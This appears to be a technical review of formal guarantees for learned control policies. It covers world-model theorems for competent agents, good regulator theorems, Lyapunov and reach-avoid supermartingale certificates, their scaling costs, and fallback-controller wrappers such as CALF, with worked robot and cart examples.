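Somebody can give the robot in the valley a new destination by changing a few memory cells, but would have to reshape the valley to redirect the ball. Flint calls this property of the robot retargetability. It suggests that asking a system to reach many different targets is a better test than watching it reach one. The courier that looks for warmth would fail this test as soon as somebody sent it to a cold room.

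On this view, an agent is a map from goals and past observations to actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about such agents, though they don't claim to define goal-directed behaviour completely. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The agent observes the complete state. P is the probability that a particular action in state s leads to state s′.

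They write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and use three time conditions: now, at the next step, and eventually. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is that of its longest alternative.

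The competence assumption is a regret bound, which limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves it)

If the robot can repair the machine with probability 0.6 or reach an engineer with probability 0.8, and δ is 0.1, its success rate must be at least 0.72, so always attempting the repair isn't enough. But the bound is relative to the best policy's success rate. If the best policy succeeds one time in a hundred, an agent that almost always fails can satisfy the bound.

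Richens and colleagues show that such an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment. Suppose that a latch opens with probability 0.7 whenever the robot presses it, and that an investigator doesn't know this number. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Describe an experiment in which the robot presses the latch ten times, returning to the same state after each attempt.
2. Offer the robot a choice between two goals: the latch opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The goals start with different actions, so the first action shows which one the robot has chosen.
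3. Repeat the offer for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note where the choice switches.

For r = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, so an optimal robot bets on more than six. For r = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so it bets on at most seven. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. The investigator only needs to know what the robot would choose in each case. A robot with δ above zero may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are about equally likely, which makes the switching point less precise.

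The main theorem bounds the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the latch with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.097 at depth 51 and 0.031 at depth 501. For any δ below 1, it tends to zero as the depth n grows, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the competence assumption for long enough goals. The bound is less informative for rare events: for an event with probability 0.001, it is still about 0.007 at depth 51, seven times the event's probability. An agent can therefore meet the competence assumption while being badly wrong about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

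This result requires an agent that is competent at many goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. The cart shows that a guarantee for one goal set can also hold for an agent whose behaviour gives very little information about its environment. Without disturbances, u = −0.5x brings the cart to zero for every motor strength b between 0 and 4, so the policy doesn't determine b.

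The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents were trained on recordings of random behaviour of varying length. With more training data, the agents achieved deeper goals and the recovered model became more accurate, with an average error that fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so it is encouraging that the method still worked. However, 20 states is very few. The proof also covers only fully observed environments, and it shows that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

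### Competence in pieces

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to some depth is very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal violates the regret bound at some depth. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound when a task is repeated. If an agent achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one task, it achieves less than half of the best possible rate on a goal that requires 69 independent repetitions of that task.

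They therefore certify one transition at a time. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and require competence on those goals alone. If δ is below 0.5, the error for a certified transition satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For the latch with δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.038 at depth 51, compared with 0.097 from the earlier theorem. But the part that depends on δ doesn't shrink as n grows, so at depth 1,001 the earlier bound is tighter, at 0.022 compared with 0.027.

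A more serious limitation is that the certification procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. To certify that the robot knows how often the latch opens, the auditor has to know this too. Lu and colleagues therefore present the method as an audit for a trusted testbed, and say that it doesn't extend to an unknown environment without further assumptions.

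Within a testbed, certification seems to separate what an agent has learned from what it hasn't. In a maze with 625 states, a key and a door were at certified transitions, and a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to writing on the paper. These agents planned explicitly with a model they had estimated from data, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether agents without such a component acquire a model.

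Behaviour alone leaves a further ambiguity. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour on those goals counts as competent. For example, an observer who sees a robot walk into a wall can conclude either that it is bad at reaching the door or that it is good at reaching doors in a building without that wall.

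### Does a good regulator need a model?

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed much more broadly in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does. If they were right, keeping a system in a goal set would already indicate some understanding of the system.

Their theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy must be deterministic, and even that requires strong assumptions, as Richens and colleagues point out. A policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, but it can hardly count as a model of anything.

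Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version that needs almost no assumptions. They work with deterministic systems in discrete time. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. Then an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that remain consistent as new observations arrive.

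Each internal state of the agent stands for the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the invariant set. Suppose a heater keeps a room between 18 and 21 degrees, and the invariant set pairs "on" only with temperatures from 18 to 20 and "off" only with temperatures from 19 to 21. The observer can then read "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees. As long as the system remains in the set, this belief is true whenever the heater is on.

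Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop. It counts as a good regulator because it keeps the door open. Since it has only one internal state, its "belief" is always that the environment is in one of the states in which the door stays open. They accept this result and call such a model trivial. In their account, the good set isn't a physical property of the doorstop, and a different observer could choose another one. This suits a specification, because the operator has to decide what the goal set is. But since even a doorstop meets the condition, proving that a system stays in the set is not evidence that the system is more agent-like than a doorstop.

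### Sets and utilities

Economists and decision theorists usually describe goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. This doesn't help to tell agents from marbles because, as Richens and colleagues note, even an agent that acts at random may fit some utility function and some beliefs. The difference between sets and utilities matters more when an operator specifies what an agent should do.

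A goal set corresponds to a utility of 1 for reaching the set and 0 for failing to reach it, so all successes count equally, and so do all failures. If the courier's goal set consists of all positions within a metre of the desk, stopping 90 centimetres away is as good as stopping right in front of it, and stopping two metres away is as bad as falling down the stairs.

This can reverse the choice between policies. Suppose a fast policy reaches the desk with probability 0.99 and otherwise breaks the robot, while a careful policy reaches it with probability 0.98 and otherwise stops harmlessly in the corridor. An agent that maximises the probability of reaching the goal set chooses the fast policy. But if a delivery is worth 1, a harmless stop 0 and a broken robot −10, the careful policy has the higher expected utility, 0.98 compared with 0.89.

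Some goals have no natural set of target states. Flint gives the example of a person working to make money, where there is only a gradient because a bank balance has no upper limit. An operator who wants a guarantee for a trading program has to pick a threshold, and a program that barely passes it then satisfies the guarantee as fully as one that doubles it.

Indifference can be an advantage because an agent that only has to reach a threshold bank balance has no reason to seek more money once it is there, unlike an agent that maximises the balance. The advantage disappears if the agent maximises its *probability* of reaching the set, because it then has a reason to put any amount of effort into raising 0.999 to 0.9999. A specification that asks for success with probability at least 0.99 avoids this, since every policy at or above 0.99 satisfies it equally.

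Several sets together can express a ranking. If a late delivery is worth 1, a punctual one 3 and no delivery 0, the expected utility is

P(the parcel arrives) + 2 × P(it arrives on time)

The same method works for any finite scale of outcomes. An operator can either combine the probabilities this way or require a separate minimum probability of reaching each set. In the second case, the operator doesn't have to decide how many late parcels one punctual delivery is worth, but the agent can choose any policy that meets the minimums.

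## Proving that a learned policy reaches its goal

Suppose an operator has chosen a goal set and a minimum probability of reaching it, and a designer has trained a policy that succeeds in every trial. The designer still needs a proof to guarantee that probability for untested starting states and runs of any length. There are infinitely many runs, so the designer can't check them one by one. The usual solution is a certificate, a function of the state whose properties the designer can check one step at a time. Together, these properties establish the guarantee for the whole run.

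### Lyapunov functions

For the cart, distance from zero is such a function. Let V(x) = |x|, with the policy u = −0.5x, b = 1 and no disturbance. V halves at every step, so outside the goal set |x| ≤ 0.25 it falls by at least 0.125 each time. Since V cannot go below zero, a cart that starts at 10 reaches the goal set within 10/0.125 = 80 steps. It actually needs only six, but the bound follows from comparing each position with the next, without calculating a trajectory.

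*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the standard definition of a Lyapunov function for a system that has no random disturbances and should settle at a point. The function is continuous, zero at that point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with each step from any other state. If such a function exists, the point is asymptotically stable.

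Stability follows because V never rises along a run, so a run that starts where V ≤ c stays in that region. This requirement excludes some policies that reach their goal. The antenna dish from earlier has no Lyapunov function, even though it approaches north from every angle, because it may first turn almost all the way round. V would have to be close to zero just clockwise of north, but from there the dish turns through south, where V has some fixed positive value, so V would have to rise on the way.

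A certificate may also cover only some of the starting states. Under the earlier policy u = x³ − x, V = |x| decreases only for positions between −1 and 1, which make up the whole region of attraction. For more complicated systems, the certified region is usually smaller than the region of attraction.

Proving arrival in finitely many steps requires V to fall by at least some fixed amount at each step outside the goal set. The cart that creeps towards the edge of the interval fails this test because its steps shrink towards zero. The proof can still hold under bounded disturbances. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the cart's next distance from zero is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so the same V still falls by at least 0.025 per step outside the goal set, but the guaranteed arrival time for a cart starting at 10 rises from 80 steps to 400.

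### When V falls only on average

Random disturbances can occasionally push V up whatever the policy does, so the natural replacement is to require only that V falls in expectation. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given its history, is never above its current value. A gambler's wealth in a casino is an example.

*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) starts from ranking supermartingales. A ranking supermartingale is a function V of the state that is never negative and falls by at least some ε > 0 in expectation at each step from a state outside the goal set. If a policy has such a function, the system reaches the goal set with probability 1, in an expected number of steps of at most V(start)/ε.

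This doesn't rule out a visit to a forbidden state on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added the missing part with the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

1. V ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
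3. V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some ε > 0, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V − ε at every state outside the goal set where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 10. Suppose the cart starts within a metre of zero and has stairs on both sides, 10 metres from zero, so every position with |x| ≥ 10 is unsafe. At each step, somebody bumps into the cart with probability 0.01 and pushes it 12 metres to the right. Otherwise there is no disturbance.

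The function V = |x| satisfies the first three conditions immediately. For the fourth, the expected distance after a step is at most 0.5|x| + 0.01 × 12 = 0.5|x| + 0.12, so V falls in expectation by at least 0.5|x| − 0.12, which is more than 0.005 outside the goal set. Therefore, with probability at least 0.9, the cart reaches the goal without first touching the stairs.

The proof follows V until the cart either arrives or reaches a state with V ≥ 10. One of these must eventually happen, because V cannot go below zero and so cannot keep falling by 0.005 on average forever. If the probability of reaching V ≥ 10 were above 0.1, the expected value of V when one of these happens would be above 1, which is higher than its starting value. This is impossible because V is a supermartingale, so its expected value cannot grow. Similarly, a gambler who enters a casino with £1 and cannot borrow has at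 most a 10% chance of ever holding £10, whatever her strategy.

The true probability is higher than the bound of 0.9. A cart that starts at 1 needs two steps without a bump, so it succeeds with probability 0.99², or about 0.98. The bound depends only on how much larger V is on unsafe states than on starting states. If the cart may start up to 2 metres away, this V has to be halved to meet the second condition. Its value at the stairs then drops to 5, and the same argument gives a bound of only 0.8.

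Cao and colleagues point out that the theorem also assumes the system never leaves the region on which V is defined. For the cart, the interval |x| ≤ 24 satisfies this assumption, since 24/2 + 12 = 24. If there are unsafe states, p cannot be 1, because the threshold would be infinite.

None of this keeps the cart in the goal set after it arrives. Ansaripour and colleagues ensure that it eventually stays by requiring the expected decrease in part of the goal set as well. The decrease must hold wherever V ≥ M, and outside the goal set V must exceed M by enough that no single step can get there from a state where V ≤ M. Each time V falls to M or below, the probability that the system leaves the goal set again is then at most a fixed q below 1. The probability that it leaves N times is at most qᴺ, which tends to zero, so with probability 1 it eventually stays. If q is 0.86, for example, the probability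 of fifty departures is below 0.1%. The argument requires a maximum step size, which excludes Gaussian noise.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

V = |x| was easy to guess. For a policy that is itself a neural network, there is usually no obvious candidate, so researchers train a second neural network to represent V. Training alone proves nothing, however, because it only adjusts V at the states it happens to sample. Žikelić and colleagues therefore alternate between a learner and a verifier:

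1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the goal set and −1 in unsafe states.
2. Train V, and usually the policy as well, to reduce violations of the four conditions at a finite collection of states.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check succeeds, stop. If not, add the states where it failed to the collection, make the grid finer and return to step 2.

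Step 3 is the hard one, because there are infinitely many states and a computer can only test finitely many. The solution uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. In the cart example without disturbances, this constant is 1 for V, 0.5 for the policy and 1 for the dynamics. Combining them gives

K = 1 × (1 × (0.5 + 1) + 1) = 2.5

The one-step drop in V can therefore differ by at most 2.5 between positions a metre apart. Suppose the verifier tests points 0.08 metres apart, starting at the edges of the goal set. Every position outside the goal set is then within 0.04 metres of a tested point, so the drop there differs from the drop at that point by at most 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1. The drop is at least 0.125 at the tested points, so it is positive between them too. About 400 points cover the range from −16 to 16.

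The bound K is loose. The drop is 0.5|x|, which changes by only 0.5 per metre, so a grid five times coarser would have been enough if the verifier had used that rate. Such bounds are often much looser for neural networks, so Žikelić and colleagues penalise large Lipschitz constants in the training objective. When disturbances are random, the verifier also has to bound the expected value of V, by dividing the range of the disturbance into intervals and weighting each by its probability.

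If time runs out before the check succeeds, the algorithm returns "unknown". The policy may still reach its goal. The check may have failed because no certificate of the chosen form exists, the grid is too coarse, or training hasn't found the right V.

In the 2022 experiments, the policy and V each had two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 17,000 parameters per network for a two-dimensional state. The highest probabilities the algorithm could certify within three hours were 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system with limited control force, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum with noise, and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. A simpler method that first certified arrival and only then accounted for the unsafe states reached 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

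A further experiment matters more for what one can prove about an already trained policy. Žikelić and colleagues gave the algorithm policies with only a fifth of the usual preliminary training. When the algorithm could train V but not change the policy, it failed on all three tasks. When it could change both, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. So a certificate obtained this way often belongs to a policy that the algorithm has altered to make the proof possible, and certifying a finished policy without changing it is harder.

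### Certificates from value functions

Reinforcement learning already produces a critic, a function of the state that reflects long-run success. Two recent papers examine how far the critic can serve as the certificate.

Long and colleagues start with a case that they can solve exactly. The state follows x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), so x doubles at each step without the control u, and each step costs x² + u². With future costs discounted by a factor γ, the optimal policy brings x to zero only when γ is above 1/3. With a smaller γ, later costs count for so little that the optimal policy lets x grow. An existing method adds a quadratic term to the value function to make it a Lyapunov function, but it proves stability only for γ above 0.809, so it cannot confirm that the policy works when γ is between 1/3 and 0.809.

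Long and colleagues narrow the gap by letting V rise temporarily. Their generalized Lyapunov function has to satisfy

(1/M) × (σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x)

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the σs are non-negative weights that average at least 1. If V were at least as high at all of the next M states as it is now, the left side could not be smaller than the right. So at least one of those states must have a lower V, but V may go up before it comes down. With M = 2, the provable range in the example extends down to 0.623, and larger values of M bring it closer to 1/3.

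A pendulum with a weak motor shows why this helps. It has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the upright position, so many natural measures of progress get worse before they get better. Long and colleagues trained policies and certificates together for such a pendulum, then verified them with a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs of neural networks. The volume of the certified region was 42.9 with the ordinary one-step condition, 76.7 with M = 2 and 89.6 with M = 3. The improvement was much smaller for a path-tracking task (21.8 to 23.9) and for a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane (103.3 to 113.5). Verification also took longer, because the program has to bound several future states instead of one.

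Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, choose the reward so that no correction is needed. For a task such as returning to a target set again and again, the agent receives 1 at every step in the set and 0 elsewhere. The certificate is the highest possible value minus the actual value:

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(x)

For the cart with γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. A cart at 10 reaches the goal in six steps and then stays there, so its value is 100 × 0.99⁶, or about 94.1, and W is 5.9. Over the next six steps, W falls to 4.9, 3.9, 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0. W is roughly the number of steps remaining.

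Abate and colleagues prove that this works for finite and continuous state spaces, and extend it to any task expressible in linear temporal logic. But they assume that the policy already succeeds with probability 1 and that a common bound on the expected arrival time exists. The theorem therefore provides a good candidate for W, but proving that a given policy succeeds still requires checking that W falls where it should.

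They tested the check in a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they tried one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The check accepted all the successful policies and rejected all the others, which matched the results of an independent program that calculates such probabilities. They could compute the values exactly in this maze by solving linear equations, and they leave neural networks to future work.

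That remaining step could be difficult because the values along the cart's run (94.1, 95.1, 96.1 and so on) are only about 1% apart. A critic accurate to within 1% would be excellent by ordinary standards, but it could still put two neighbouring states in the wrong order, and then W would rise where it has to fall.

### Why cost grows with dimension

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) merges the learner and the verifier for systems in continuous time. The method divides the state space into cells, computes the worst possible violation of each certificate condition in every cell, and uses the sum as the training objective. Once the sum is zero, V satisfies the conditions everywhere and no separate check is necessary. To save memory, the program regularly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions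 comfortably.

They tested the method on a simple random process that can have any number of state variables without changing its basic form. To certify a success probability of 95%, a desktop computer needed:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The earlier method used for comparison ran out of memory at three variables, after creating more than 430,000 cells. The newer method is real progress, but each additional variable still multiplies the number of cells by between 5 and 12. As with any grid, the number grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 400 points cover one variable, covering two at the same spacing takes 160,000, and covering six takes about 4 × 10¹⁵. Adaptive cells reduce the base of this growth, but it remains exponential.

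More complicated dynamics require even more computation. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and certificate for a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which has to go from near-hovering to forward flight. The model has only three state variables, but the computation took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells. The controller succeeded in every simulated run, so its actual success rate is probably well above the certified 95%.

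Deeper networks can also require a finer grid, because a common upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the bounds for its layers. If each layer can enlarge differences by a factor of 3, the product is 27 for three layers and 59,049 for ten. The grid must become finer in the same proportion along every dimension. Some of the growth in the bound reflects steeper functions, but much of it occurs because the bound is crude.

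By comparison, tracking the position and velocity of ten pedestrians on the floor would give the courier robot in the entrance hall 40 state variables for the pedestrians alone. As a rough extrapolation, a certificate would need about 10³⁰ cells, even if each variable beyond the fifth multiplied the number of cells by only 5. A clever choice of variables might avoid most of this growth, but faster computers won't. This growth is one reason some researchers leave the learned policy unproved and rely on switching to a fallback policy.

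Using polynomials instead of neural networks makes the computation grow more slowly with the number of variables. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses polynomials for the dynamics, the controller and the certificate, and needs no grid. A polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, and a standard type of convex optimization can search for such a sum. The computation grows with the cube of the number of terms. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms in two variables and 210 in six, so going from two variables to six multiplies the computation by about 2,700.

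Their certificates can also depend on the time left. For each number i of remaining steps, a function R(x, i) gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within i steps without entering the unsafe set, after a small correction for approximation errors. For the cart that people sometimes bump into, the exact probability from x = 1 is 0.98 with two steps left and 0 with one. A single function of the position cannot represent this difference, so time-dependent certificates are better suited to goals with deadlines. They require (H + 1)³ times as much computation for a deadline of H steps, or 9,261 times as much when H is 20. Mazouz and colleagues find that the time-dependent version can often offset this by using lower-degree polynomials.

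### Verified everywhere or checked on samples

Two groups report results that appear to escape these limits, but they checked the conditions only at random states. Long and colleagues report that their certificates for policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms satisfied the decrease condition at all 10,000 states tested for a pendulum and all 1,000,000 tested for a cart that has to swing up a pole. Kong and colleagues obtained a certificate for a system with ten state variables in about a minute and a half.

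In the ten-variable case, the conditions hold with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ on all but at most 0.013% of the state space. Kong and colleagues say that they cannot exclude a violation in the remainder, and that the certified success probability of above 0.9999 follows only if the conditions hold there too.

In ten dimensions, a box with only 0.013% of the total volume can cover about 41% of every variable's range, because 0.41¹⁰ is roughly 0.00013. For the million tests on the cart with the pole, which has four independent state variables, a failure-free result is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a bad region that covers about 4% of each variable's range.

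The location of the bad region also matters more than its volume. Suppose the decrease condition fails only in a narrow doorway that makes up a ten-thousandth of a building's floor area, but the courier must pass through it on every delivery. The courier could get stuck there every time. Sampling positions uniformly from the floor would rarely reveal the problem, but watching a few deliveries would. A designer who must rely on sampling should therefore draw many samples from states the policy visits, and also test complete runs.

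Sampling is still useful for finding errors. Kong and colleagues trained their certificates to satisfy the required conditions, but before they adjusted the last layer, every certificate violated some condition at one or more sampled states. A single violation rules out a proposed certificate, and finding one by sampling takes much less computation than running a full verifier.

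## Guarantees borrowed from a fallback controller

The certificates in the previous section are proofs about the learned policy itself, and the computation they require rises steeply with the number of state variables. When that computation is impractical, a designer may still have a simpler controller that reaches the goal slowly or wastefully, such as a robot-arm controller that is stable but uses too much energy. The designer can then leave the learned policy without a proof and switch between the two so that the combination reaches the goal because the simpler controller does. The simpler controller is called the fallback policy, and the learned one is called the base policy.

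Engineers first used this arrangement for safety. Malaniya and colleagues summarise the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which an unverified controller runs the system until a monitor predicts a loss of safety and a certified backup takes over. Shielding checks each proposed action against a formal safety specification and rejects or replaces any that violate it. Both methods depend on knowing what is dangerous. A Simplex monitor, for example, has to switch while the backup can still recover, so someone must work out which states the backup can recover from.

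The methods in this section instead aim to reach a goal, and they need neither that kind of monitor nor a model of the environment. But they assume that the fallback controller reaches the goal from every state, so switching to it at any point still leads to the goal.

### Critic as Lyapunov Function

Critic as Lyapunov Function (CALF) lets the learned policy act only while the critic reports progress. The original 2024 paper covers systems without random disturbances, and Yaremenko and colleagues extended the method to random ones. Their critic estimates future cost, so lower values are better. The agent stores the critic from its last successful update, together with the value that this critic gave. At each step, it does the following:

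1. It observes the state and picks the action with the lowest predicted cost according to the stored critic.
2. It tries to refit the critic to recent data under two constraints. The new value must be at least ν below the stored value, where ν is a small positive number, and it must lie between two limits that grow with the distance from the goal.
3. If such a fit exists, the agent stores the new critic and its value and takes the chosen action.
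4. If no such fit exists, the agent takes the fallback's action and leaves the stored critic and value as they were.

Leaving the stored value unchanged in step 4 is essential. Osinenko and colleagues point out that switching arbitrarily between two policies can fail to reach the goal even if each policy would reach it alone. For example, suppose one policy takes a courier robot to the desk through the north door and the other through the south door. A robot that switches policy whenever it is halfway to a door can go back and forth forever. Because the stored value stays unchanged, CALF can't repeatedly return control to the learned policy for the same progress.

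A successful update doesn't always mean the robot has moved closer to its goal, because the critic's value can also fall when its parameters change. The two limits restrict this only loosely. Yaremenko and colleagues recommend setting them to multiples of the squared distance from the goal, and their experiment used multipliers of 0.1 and 1,000. When the squared distance is 2, the critic's value can then be anything from 0.2 to 2,000. The guarantee relies only on the fact that the stored value can't fall by ν forever without going below zero, so the updates eventually stop succeeding and the fallback keeps control from then on.

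The experiment used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot, which had to drive from the point (−1, −1) to the origin. A patch of difficult ground, 20 centimetres wide, lay on the straight line between the two points. The robot could move at only one centimetre per second on the patch, so driving across the middle would take about 20 seconds of a 50-second episode. The fallback's steering formula did not account for the patch, so CALF had to learn to go round it.

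Yaremenko and colleagues trained each learning agent for at least 40 episodes with each of 20 random seeds, and reproduced the best runs on the physical robot. CALF reached the goal in every episode. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached it in at most 30% of episodes, although they had pre-trained it to start at about the fallback's level. A variant of CALF without the fallback reached the goal in about half of its episodes, which suggests that the fallback accounts for much of the reliability. CALF also accumulated a lower total penalty than the fallback alone, close to that of a controller that planned ten steps ahead with a model of the robot.

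The proof's limit on updates, which eventually stops the learned policy, can't explain this success rate. With ν at one millionth, even a starting value of 0.2 allows about 200,000 successful updates, whereas an episode has 500 steps. CALF reached the goal because the fallback and the learned policy worked well together within those steps.

### The wrapper and the inheritance theorem

CALF has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every step. Malaniya and colleagues removed this requirement in CALF-Wrapper, which uses a trained base policy and its critic without changing either. The critic estimates future reward, so higher values are better. Multi-CALF, discussed earlier, also combines a learned policy with one that has a guarantee.

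The wrapper stores a reference value v†, which starts as the critic's value for the initial state. At each step outside the goal set, it lets the base policy act in either of two cases:

- *Critic acceptance*: the critic's value for the current state is at least v† + ν. The wrapper then raises v† to that value.
- *Random acceptance*: a random draw succeeds, which happens at step t with a probability of at most ρ(t). This leaves v† unchanged unless the critic condition also holds.

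Otherwise the fallback acts. By default, it also acts whenever the state is in the goal set. For example, suppose that v† is −400, ν is 1 and random acceptance is off. If the critic's next readings are −396, −398 and −395, the base policy acts at the first and third, and the fallback acts at the second. The second reading is higher than the starting value of −400 but lower than the −396 that the wrapper stored after the first.

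The designer chooses probabilities ρ(t) whose sum over all steps is finite. Malaniya and colleagues use ρ(t) = pλᵗ, with λ below 1, so random acceptance becomes rarer at a constant rate. Their main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The critic's value never exceeds some ceiling.
- The fallback has the goal-reaching property from every state, with a permitted failure probability of ε.

The wrapped policy then has the same property with the same ε. A designer can satisfy the assumption about the critic by clipping its output. For instance, the pendulum's reward is never positive, so no true value is above zero, and replacing positive estimates with zero changes no correct estimate.

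The proof shows that the base policy acts only finitely often.

*Critic acceptances.* Each one raises v† by at least ν, and v† never falls and never passes the ceiling. Their number is therefore at most

(ceiling − starting value) / ν

The expected number of random acceptances is at most the sum of all the ρ(t). This sum is finite, so the number of random acceptances is finite with probability 1.

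With probability 1, the base policy therefore stops acting after some step, and the fallback acts at every step from then on. Whatever state the agent is in at any given step k, the fallback fails from there with probability at most ε. So the event that the fallback acts at every step from k onward and the agent still fails to reach the goal has probability at most ε. As k increases, this event grows to include every failing run, except for a set of runs with probability zero. The total probability of failure is therefore at most ε.

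Yaremenko and colleagues end their proof differently, by conditioning on the time of the last successful critic update and applying the fallback's success probability from then on. But whether an update was the last one depends on what happens afterwards. If updates tend to succeed while the fallback is making progress, then the fallback is more likely than usual to have failed in a run without further updates. Choosing k in advance avoids this problem, and the same repair works for CALF.

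The argument does not depend on the quality of the base policy or the accuracy of the critic. A base policy that acted at random, or moved away from the goal whenever it could, would have the same guarantee.

### A finite number can be very large

Suppose the critic gives a pendulum's starting state a value of −400, the ceiling is 0, and ν is 0.0155, the setting Malaniya and colleagues used for this task. The theorem then allows about 25,800 critic acceptances. Their test episodes last 200 steps, so the base policy could act at practically every step and use less than 1% of the allowed acceptances.

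The uniform theorems use the limit on base-policy actions to bound the time needed to reach the goal. If the base policy acts at most N times, its actions divide the run into at most N + 1 stretches under the fallback. Suppose the fallback needs ℓ consecutive steps to reach the goal. Then a run of (N + 1)ℓ steps must contain a long enough stretch, because N + 1 shorter stretches and N base-policy actions add up to at most (N + 1)ℓ − 1 steps.

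For example, if a fallback halves the distance to the goal at every step and starts each stretch at most 100 times the permitted distance away, seven consecutive steps are enough, since 2⁷ is 128. Without random acceptances, the deadline is then about 180,600 steps. The simulated pendulum makes 20 steps per second, so it is guaranteed to reach the goal within about two and a half hours, but its episodes last ten seconds.

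A larger ν shortens the deadline considerably. At 256 times the default value, ν is almost 4, which allows at most 100 critic acceptances and gives a deadline of 707 steps, or about 35 seconds. When Malaniya and colleagues varied ν for a well-trained pendulum policy, the average return rose slightly at first and began to fall only at about this point. So in this task, a deadline short enough for an operator to use would have reduced the return little or not at all. In two of their other tasks, returns began to fall at about 16 times the default, and in the remaining one they tended to fall, irregularly, as ν increased.

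### How the wrapper performed

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks. A pendulum and a pole on a cart had to swing upright and stay there, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface, and a wheeled robot had to reach a goal region, with a bonus for intercepting a moving treasure on the way. From each training run, they took a weak, a medium and a strong version of the base policy, as measured by return without the wrapper. They ran 100 trials of each version at each of six settings of the random acceptance rule.

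The weak pendulum policy is the hardest test, because it never reached the goal on its own, whereas the fallback always did. The results depend heavily on the setting:

| Setting | Chance of random acceptance at the end of the episode | Actions supplied by the fallback | Trials that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Guarded | below 0.01% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Moderate | 7% | 69.9% | 99% |
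| Balanced | 20% | 55.5% | 72% |
| High | 46% | 32.3% | 12% |
| Almost Open | 90% | 6.7% | 2% |

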